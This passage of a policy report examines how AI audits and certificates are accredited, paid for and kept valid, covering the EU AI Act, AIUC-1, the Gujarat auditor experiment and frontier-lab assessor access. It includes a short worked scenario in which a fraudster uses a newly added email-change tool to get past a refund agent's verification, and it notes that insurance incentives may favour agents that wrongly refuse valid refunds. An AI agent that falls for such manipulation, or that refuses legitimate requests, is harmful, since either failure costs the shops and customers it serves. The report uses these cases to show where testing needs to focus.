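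On 10 March 2026, BSI (2026) announced accreditation from ANAB in the United States, adding to its accreditations from UKAS and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the Dutch accreditation body. It was the first certification body with all three. This helps BSI sell certificates in several markets, but the three accreditation bodies all examined the same kind of work. BSI's announcement also suggested that clients could use accredited certification to demonstrate that their AI systems are developed and deployed ethically, which overstates what a certificate about management can show.

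### When EU law requires a notified body

In the schemes above, companies apply for certificates because customers want them. The EU AI Act makes assessment a legal condition for selling high-risk systems, but it involves an outside body in only some cases. Jacobs and colleagues worked out which procedure applies to which system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
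| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product |

A company that follows European harmonised standards is presumed to meet the law. A company that builds face recognition for stadiums can therefore avoid assessment by an outside body, called a notified body, if such standards exist and it follows them completely. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

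The rules in the last row of the table have gaps. AI in a regulated product normally counts as high-risk only if the law for that product already requires a third-party assessment, and legislators wrote most of those laws before anyone expected the products to contain AI. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment. Custom software that influences a life-or-death diagnosis can therefore avoid both the outside assessment and all of the AI Act's other high-risk requirements.

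A notified body does not always examine both the provider and its AI system. The AI Act's own procedure, used for biometrics, covers the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and continues with surveillance. Some product laws, however, let a notified body approve a design without auditing the company behind it. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would have required a quality management audit in these cases too. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that the proposal also deleted the provisions that guarantee an examination of the AI system itself, so for some products a notified body could have audited only the company.

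The four researchers work for DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if lawmakers required more outside assessment. They write in their own names, and their argument is hard to dispute. A well-run company can still release a bad model, and even a good model can deteriorate if the company doesn't monitor it.

Each EU member state has a notifying authority that designates the bodies that assess AI systems. An applicant describes which AI systems it can assess and normally attaches an accreditation certificate. It must be independent of the companies it assesses, and it can't assess a system that its own staff helped to design or sell. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant holds accreditation, and two months if it proved its competence another way. The Commission lists the designated bodies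 and the work each may do in a public database called NANDO.

BSI also announced in March 2026 that it had obtained temporary accreditation from the RvA to assess three kinds of biometric system under the AI Act: those that identify people at a distance, those that infer emotions, and those that sort people by physical or behavioural traits (BSI, 2026). BSI did not say when the accreditation ends or why it is temporary. The Dutch authorities can use the accreditation as evidence of BSI's competence, but BSI also needs designation before its assessments count as those of a notified body. The Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and no assessment can make a banned use legal.

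The Act as adopted in 2024 required assessments for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Before booking an assessment, a provider should check the dates in the current consolidated Act and look in NANDO for a body designated for its type of system, rather than rely on an accreditation announcement.

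### Approval by the scheme owner

AIUC itself approves the audit firms for AIUC-1, which is much faster than waiting for accreditation bodies to do so. It can train auditors on a new requirement as soon as it adds one, and it knows better than an outsider what the requirement was meant to catch. If an auditor misreads the rules on tool permissions, AIUC should notice when it reviews the report.

No outside body checks AIUC in the way that UKAS checks BSI. If AIUC approves a weak auditor or sets its own tests too low, no higher body can suspend it. Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 gives some reassurance about how the firm trains people and handles conflicts of interest, but it doesn't cover AIUC-1. AIUC could close much of the gap by seeking accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 for its decisions and under ISO/IEC 17025 for its tests. The accreditation body would then have to keep up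 with a growing list of requirements, which is manageable if it assesses how AIUC introduces changes instead of approving each one.

### Registering people instead of firms

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve AI auditing: registering or certifying the people who do it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government prefers to start with the people. It left certification of AI products out of the roadmap, so the plan does not address what a product must achieve.

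The roadmap estimates that more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,500 employees, and describes the quality of their services as unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government put off certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms for practical reasons. Best practice is still forming, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the process harder to improve. Certification could also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria for IT security, where certification took six months to a year on average. Firms' services also vary so much that common accreditation requirements would be hard to write.

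UKAS presented its own accreditation project as support for the roadmap, even though the government considered the market too immature for accreditation to deliver its full benefits. The two positions are compatible because auditing a company against ISO/IEC 42001 is a well-defined task with a published standard, whereas "AI assurance" in general could mean a bias audit, a legal review or adversarial testing of a chatbot.

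A consortium is to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from clients. Registration would come later, possibly starting with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than other assurance work. One model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security specialists. The government promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

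One advantage of registration over accreditation is that it stays with auditors when they change firms. If registration were compulsory, an auditor who signed a false report could lose the right to practise and couldn't just move to another firm. Under a voluntary scheme, the auditor would lose only a title. Registration also suits small firms, for which full accreditation may cost too much. But an individual's qualifications don't show whether the firm gave them enough time, whether its AI judge works, or whether a manager rewrote the findings. A single registration also couldn't cover all the specialists needed to test the companion chatbot.

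### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

In the United States, several proposals would have government approve private organisations to assess AI companies. Supporters often call these assessors independent verification organisations. The attraction is that government would set the goals and supervise the verifiers, while private specialists would write and update the technical tests.

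California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was an early proposal for accrediting AI auditors. Under its 2025 text, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have its own plan for keeping the risks of certified products at an acceptable level. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer would have a defence in court if its certified product injured someone or damaged property.

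Congress has also considered the idea, in a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, but as a draft it imposed no duties.

The legal protection is the most disputed feature, and its strength depends on the wording. Immunity would stop an injured person's case at the start. A presumption that the developer took reasonable care would let the case go ahead, but the injured person would have to produce evidence to rebut it. The weakest version would only let the jury consider certification alongside the other evidence.

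Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot expects a hypothetical $2 million a year in claims from injured users. A certificate costs $150,000 and gives the company a legal defence that defeats three quarters of those claims. The company avoids $1.5 million a year in claims, so it will buy the certificate even if the audit never makes the chatbot safer. Injured users and their families bear the $1.5 million instead. Everyone may still benefit if the audit prevents most of the injuries. But if the auditor certifies a chatbot that should have failed, users are worse off than without certification, because the chatbot is the same and their claims are weaker.

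A legislator who wants to reward certification could reduce the danger by limiting the defence to the harms auditors tested for and denying it to companies that withheld evidence. EU law offers no such defence. Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE mark a product carries after its conformity assessment gives no protection against product liability.

Governments could also assess AI products themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for those developers, whose most serious risks also involve secrets that a government may not want to share with private firms, but it wouldn't work for thousands of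 AI customer-service agents.

Government assessors can be weak as well. The same framework would require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before a release. But CAISI couldn't block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

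### What a good auditor can't fix

The arrangements differ mainly in what they approve and who can take the approval away:

| Route | What gets approved | Who can withdraw approval | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A firm, for a stated activity | The accreditation body | Slow to cover new kinds of test |
| Scheme owner's approval | A firm, for one scheme | The scheme owner | No outside check on the owner |
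| Professional registration | A person | The professional body | Doesn't cover the firm's methods |
| Government licence | A private verifier | The government | Legal protection can reward a weak check |

A competent, honest auditor can still produce a useless audit if the rules require assessing the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

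New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but they don't require accreditation or any particular qualification. Such a requirement would have improved the arithmetic in the audits, which mainly compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. It wouldn't have brought more tools under the law or made auditors look at disability or age.

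Accreditation helps only partly with the first of the three failures. An assessor can find that a laboratory's method misses most wrong payments, but can't add a harm that the scheme owner left out. AIUC-1 could have properly accredited auditors and still not cover a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. Registered professionals might do slightly better on the second failure, because a code of ethics could oblige them to report a serious danger outside the agreed scope. An accreditation body could ask firms to include the same duty in their procedures.

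The third failure is the biggest risk for licensed verifiers whose certification provides a legal defence, for the reasons given in the chatbot example. AIUC's approach has a milder version of this problem because it chose which harms to cover with business customers in mind. A government licence could in principle be best at avoiding all three failures, because elected officials can decide which harms matter and revoke a verifier's licence. Whether it is depends on how many competent people the government hires to supervise the verifiers.

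### An accord without auditor qualifications

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over frontier models:

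1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay aligned during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them as well
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

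Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objected to the third layer. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord asks for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Mascellino's account of the two-page document doesn't mention auditor qualifications either. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. She also praises the joint AICPA and AIUC offering without mentioning that Schellman audits for AIUC-1.

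The objection is still correct. ISO/IEC 17021-1 would stop a certification body from advising a company on its management system and then certifying that system. Under the accord's reported terms, only the undefined word "independent" would stop a company from hiring the firm that designed its controls to audit them. Desai's remedies are mostly sensible: minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and outside review of the auditors' work.

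Requiring accreditation now would be a mistake. The existing accreditations for AI mostly concern management systems, and a firm can hold one without being able to find a hidden flaw in a frontier model's monitoring. METR's researcher found such a flaw at Anthropic in March, and METR's claim to competence rests on its published work. Desai herself accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A frontier audit probably needs technical evaluators to attack the controls and assurance professionals to check whether the company disclosed everything relevant.

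On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

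Companies have to hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so at first the auditors may have no agreed requirements to audit against. A company could also meet the first deadline by signing a contract for a very small study on December 31. To show a more serious commitment, it could publish the auditor's name, qualifications and other business with the company, along with the scope of the audit and the date of the first report.

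## Who pays the auditor and what that does to the result

In most certification, companies hire their own auditors, as the AI companies promised to do by the end of December. The software company picks and pays the auditor for its refund agent, and if it dislikes the result, it can hire another firm for next year's audit.

Suppose the auditor makes $20,000 a year in profit on this client and expects to keep it for five years. If it fails the agent and the client leaves, the auditor loses $100,000. If it passes a bad agent, it faces a penalty only if someone finds out. With a 2% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million for honesty to be more profitable, and with a 20% chance, it would have to exceed $500,000.

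An auditor can keep a client without lying, by accepting a written policy instead of asking for logs, calling a serious fault minor, or spending two days on a job that needs five. Even if all auditors believe their own verdicts, companies will tend to choose the lenient ones, and strict firms will lose business. Auditors also attract clients with speed, and Lenny Zeltser recalls in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A reputation for strictness should appeal to clients who want buyers to believe them, but the badge looks the same whichever auditor did the work.

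Credit ratings are the best-known precedent. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked a grade could try another agency. Many securities with top grades turned out to be very risky. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that point to the payment model as a possible cause. In one agency, the team that monitored such securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, so the agency did not lack competence. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the first agency had more business at stake.

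### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of changing how auditors are paid. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees, and the state regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average. A proper audit cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

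The researchers, working with the regulator, took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
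- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The remaining factories still chose and paid their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of these factories.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

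The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but some remained. For particles, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Accrediting one of these firms would have covered both its honest reports and its false ones.

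About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of it. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also account for much of the difference in average pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had records of violations.

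The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It ordered closures or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Certification would have the same weakness if auditors reported faults truthfully but the scheme owner rarely withdrew a certificate.

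### What the experiment can't separate

Each factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus started later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, but it started at the same time for all the factories in the new system, so another change at that time could have caused the rise.

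Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or hand some of it back to the factory as a bribe. Auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients without random assignment, and without a fixed fee, auditors might not earn enough to do the work. Tentative evidence suggests that checks matter by themselves. After the colleges checked an auditor's work at a factory under the old system, that auditor's reports on factories under that system became more accurate.

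The researchers estimate the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The central fund also used money raised for the study, so the results don't show whether factories would have accepted a levy.

Repeat checks could be easier for AI products than for pollution, because the software company can keep a copy of the version the auditors tested, whereas a river changes between measurements. But the results depend more on the testers' skill. One red team may break an agent that another couldn't, while two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney.

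### AIUC as standard-setter, tester, certifier and insurer

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. If a software company fails certification, AIUC could lose it as both a certification client and an insurance customer. AIUC could also attract more business of both kinds by relaxing a requirement that many applicants find difficult.

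Zeltser considers this the most consequential problem with the scheme and compares it to the credit-rating model. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that the combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser also objects that the seller chooses its auditor, and that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which to submit. AIUC has a definition it could use, which it proposed to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

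AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. Rating agencies had no such stake in the securities they graded. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on the terms of the insurance policy.

Suppose AIUC's testers find a fault in the refund agent that has a 30% chance of causing the $4 million weekend loss within a year, and that AIUC would earn $150,000 by certifying and insuring the agent anyway. (The figures are invented.) If the policy covers the whole loss, AIUC can expect to pay $1.2 million, so it should refuse. If the policy pays at most $250,000, the expected cost is $75,000, and passing the agent is profitable. If the software company takes the certificate without the insurance, AIUC pays nothing for the loss. Insurers also commonly pass part of their risk to reinsurers, which further weakens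 the incentive to refuse a faulty agent.

Even a generous policy makes AIUC pay only for harms that lead to claims:

| Harm | Who suffers it | Would it lead to an insurance claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays fraudsters | The shop | Probably, because the loss is large and easy to document |
| The agent leaks addresses | Customers and the shop | For the shop's costs, but seldom for each customer's |
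| The agent refuses valid $30 refunds | Customers | Rarely, because few people sue over $30 |
| A chatbot gives a teenager a method of suicide | The teenager and the family | Possibly, after a lawsuit, if the policy covers injury |
| A teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot | The teenager | Rarely, because the cause is hard to prove |
| A user writes cruel messages with a chatbot's help | A classmate | Hardly ever |
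| A model helps with a major cyberattack | Large numbers of strangers | Yes, but the losses could far exceed the policy limit |

AIUC's reply is therefore fairly convincing for wrong payments but weak for most other harms. Insurance may even lead to more wrongly refused refunds. An insurer pays when the agent refunds a fraudster but hardly ever when it turns away an honest customer, so it would prefer an agent that refuses too often. A separate limit on unnecessary refusals would correct for this.

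AIUC could help outsiders judge how strongly its insurance business motivates it to test accurately by publishing how many certified agents it insures, the coverage limits, how much of the risk it keeps and what it has paid in claims. It could also let a separate body decide which agents to certify while remaining the insurer. It would still want accurate tests, but it would no longer lose a certification fee when an applicant failed.

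### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Companies can't shop for a lenient auditor | Each new auditor has to learn the product |
| Pooled fees | The auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the client | Someone has to set the fees and collect the money |
| Repeat checks by a second body | False passes are more likely to come to light | Extra testing, and the second body needs supervision too |
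| Limits on consulting | Auditors don't check their own advice or protect a larger contract | The audit fee is still a reason to be lenient |
| Auditor liability | A false pass becomes expensive | Higher fees, and auditors may avoid the hardest harms |
| Published failures | Buyers can see who failed and which auditors pass nearly everyone | Weak products may never apply |

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to limit consulting, the option that disrupts existing business least. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States restricted what else auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a body to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Gujarat did require rotation, but that didn't stop the false reports. Like the US rules, ISO's impartiality rules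 for certification bodies restrict consulting but leave the client to choose and pay the certifier.

Auditor liability could apply to harms that no insurer covers, but an injured person would have to show that the auditor was careless and that a proper audit would have prevented the injury. One large judgment could also bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator. Careless auditors should remain liable, but Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided victims still have someone to sue.

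Repeat checks are probably the best place to start, because a scheme owner can introduce them without a new law. Before certificates are issued, a second laboratory could repeat a fifth of the tests with new prompts on a random sample of products. If AIUC found no wrong payments in 10,000 conversations and the second laboratory found 15 in 2,000, one of them would have made a serious mistake. AIUC already approves auditors, so it could also assign them to applicants, but it shouldn't choose the laboratory that checks its own tests.

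Pooled fees are harder to arrange because someone has to fund the pool. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the audited company pay: insurers, funds run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, an industry-wide levy, and combinations of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because insurers profit from measuring risk accurately. This argument applies best to an insurer that hires an independent auditor before offering a policy. It applies less well to AIUC, which also sells the certificate and employs two of the paper's authors.

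The shops that use the refund agent would benefit from paying for the deeper audit together. In the earlier example, it would cost each of the 100 shops $1,500 and cut its expected loss by $3,000. But a shop that didn't contribute would get the same safer agent for free, so many shops would refuse to pay. The software company could instead add the $1,500 to its price and pass it to a fund that picks the auditor. The money would still come through the audited company, but that matters little if the company can't choose who receives it.

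A levy run by an industry body would prevent free riding, but the largest AI companies might control the body. A fund run by a regulator would avoid that risk but depend on politicians. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a funding model for frontier AI, citing the lack of evidence, and call for research. That is reasonable given how few experiments exist, but it shouldn't delay the cheaper remedies.

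### What outside assessors may publish

Auditors of frontier AI companies depend on those companies for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part voluntarily, and that assessors who want to see the next model may feel pressure to soften their findings on the current one. Turning down a fee doesn't remove this pressure, because an evaluator still needs access to do the work.

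METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free use of AI models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include independence, and evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. But the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

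According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI has compensated outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on favourable results. That policy would prevent OpenAI from paying more for a favourable assessment, but OpenAI could still choose a different assessor after an unfavourable one.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their assessors somewhat different rights to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Under the terms OpenAI announced in November, its four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its September principles for assessors had already included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets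 out what safety assessors should test*.

Anthropic had no veto over METR's report, so it could not keep out METR's criticism of one of its public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and wrote that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

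Redactions can remove the reasons for an auditor's conclusions while leaving the conclusions in the report. Even if a company has a sound security reason for every cut, it may find such reasons more readily when the evidence is embarrassing, so outsiders need to know how much is missing. In its spring report on four developers, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. It couldn't have said the same of its November report on Anthropic, but it could disclose how heavy the redactions were.

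Every assessor should have the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may do this, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo a training log, Apollo can at least report that it didn't see the log. This may be more useful to readers than a few extra weeks of access, because they could otherwise assume that Apollo had checked the log and found no problems.

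Any delay in publishing an auditor's report needs a fixed limit. Security researchers routinely give a company time, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, because early publication could help attackers. But if a company can keep asking for more time, it can hold back a bad report until after it has released the model, when the findings are much less useful.

These rights last only as long as the company chooses to grant them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced the company to accept any. But he finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Since the company can offer less access than it promised, it could also reduce access after a critical report. A contract guaranteeing two years of access whatever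 the assessor publishes could remove that threat, much as the flat fee in Gujarat guaranteed auditors their pay whether or not a factory passed.

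## How a certificate stays valid when the product changes

Even an auditor with guaranteed pay and access can only report on the product that existed during the audit. A week later, the software company may rewrite the refund agent's instructions, or the model developer may replace the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to their findings, so that a finding lapses automatically when one of its conditions no longer holds. This only works if the certificate describes the tested product precisely enough for someone to notice a change.

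### What a certificate has to name

"Version 3.1 of the refund agent" isn't precise enough, because the software company decides what counts as a new version. The certificate should list everything that could change the test results:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented model, with its release date | The model developer retires that release |
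| System instructions | Revision 14 | Someone deletes the sentence on checking identity |
| Filters | Input and output filters on | A shop turns one off to get faster replies |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds up to $200, transfer to staff | The software company adds a tool |
| Data sources | The shop's orders and its returns policy | The shop uploads a policy that contradicts itself |
| Interface | Chat on the shop's website | The shop connects the agent to email |
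| User group | Adult customers writing in English | The shop opens a site for teenagers |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is as vague as "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

The model's release date matters because developers often also offer a name that always points to their newest model. A certificate that gave only this name would apply to a different model after every release.

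### How one new tool can void a test result

Before paying a refund, the certified agent emails a code to the address on the customer's account and asks the customer to type it in. Customers complain that they can't update their details, so the software company adds a tool that changes the email address on an account.

A fraudster who has someone else's order number tells the agent that she has lost access to her old inbox, and the agent changes the email address. She then asks for a refund as store credit, receives the verification code in her own inbox and types it in. Because the code is correct, the agent gives her $180 in store credit.

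The model, the instructions and the refund tool are the same as in the tests. But 10,000 clean test conversations don't show whether the agent would resist this attack, because the agent couldn't change an address in any of them. The software company might honestly have considered the new tool harmless, since it doesn't move money. Testers therefore need to try a new tool in combination with the existing ones.

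### From issue to withdrawal

After issuing a certificate, a certification body carries out lighter checks between full audits, known as surveillance. In a product scheme, these should include retesting the product. For companies certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the contents list in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) also includes special audits, which take place outside the regular schedule.

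Between checks, the certification body depends on its client to report changes. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires certified healthcare organisations to report any change that affects the certificate, and AACI decides whether the change needs another assessment.

If a client no longer meets the requirements, the certification body can suspend the certificate. TUV USA's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* lists an ineffective management system and serious audit failures as grounds for suspension. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. A client that doesn't fix the problem in that time loses the certificate or part of its scope.

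Suspension doesn't switch the agent off. It keeps paying refunds in 100 shops, and the software company's website may still display the badge. The scheme should therefore make the company tell its customers within a day or so, and the certification body should run a public register that shows:

- the certified configuration
- the date and result of the latest retest
- the certificate's current status
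- past suspensions, including those the company has resolved

ISO's rules for certification bodies guarantee only that people can ask whether a certificate is valid. This is too weak for a product that changes every week, because few shops will think to ask again.

### Three calendars

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU certificate from a notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest validity | 3 years | 12 months | 5 years for AI in regulated products, 4 for listed uses |
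| Checks in between | Yearly surveillance audits | Technical tests at least every three months | Periodic audits under the AI Act's own procedure |
| Renewal | Recertification audit | Full audit | Reassessment |
| Effect of a product change | None on its own | Internal tests if the change needs formal approval | New assessment if the change is substantial |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify anything about a specific AI system, as UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) confirm. The software company could therefore replace its agent's model the day after the audit and keep the certificate, if it followed its own procedure for such changes.

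AIUC-1 has a much shorter cycle. Fin notes that a company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep its certificate valid. According to Limebear, AIUC runs tests against the production system and re-audits the full set of legal and technical controls each year. Because the certificate reflects only the annual audit, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

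Even with tests every three months, a company that updates its agent every week releases about 13 versions between one test and the next, and outside testers see only one of them. For changes that need formal review or approval, CompliancePoint lists internal testing before release. The company does this testing itself, and could avoid most of it if its approval policy is lax.

AIUC may revise its standard every quarter, which helps it respond to new attacks. Two agents certified six months apart may therefore have met different requirements, so each certificate should name the edition of the standard used.

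The European Commission's *Article 44* requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate of a system that no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act sets time limits on certificates and also requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the EU has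 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies the test to a retailer that uses a certified tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis. These changes are probably substantial if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them.

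Other changes to the tool are harder to classify. The retailer might use it for all of its job openings, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model. Any of these could change who gets an interview, even lowering the cut-off, which only requires changing a setting in the vendor's menu. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification.

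Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which influences who has to pay for later ones. If the refund agent's scheme had a similar rule, the software company could declare that shops may set any refund limit up to $200, and auditors could test the agent at $200. Declaring that "the model may change" would be a bad use of the rule, because auditors can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

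A planned change to one product can still cause problems in another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. When the vendor of the first system recalibrates it, as its change plan allows, the second may work less well even though it has not changed. The shop would face the same problem if its agent relied on another company's fraud score, so the certificate should list such scores among the data sources.

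### Matching the response to the change

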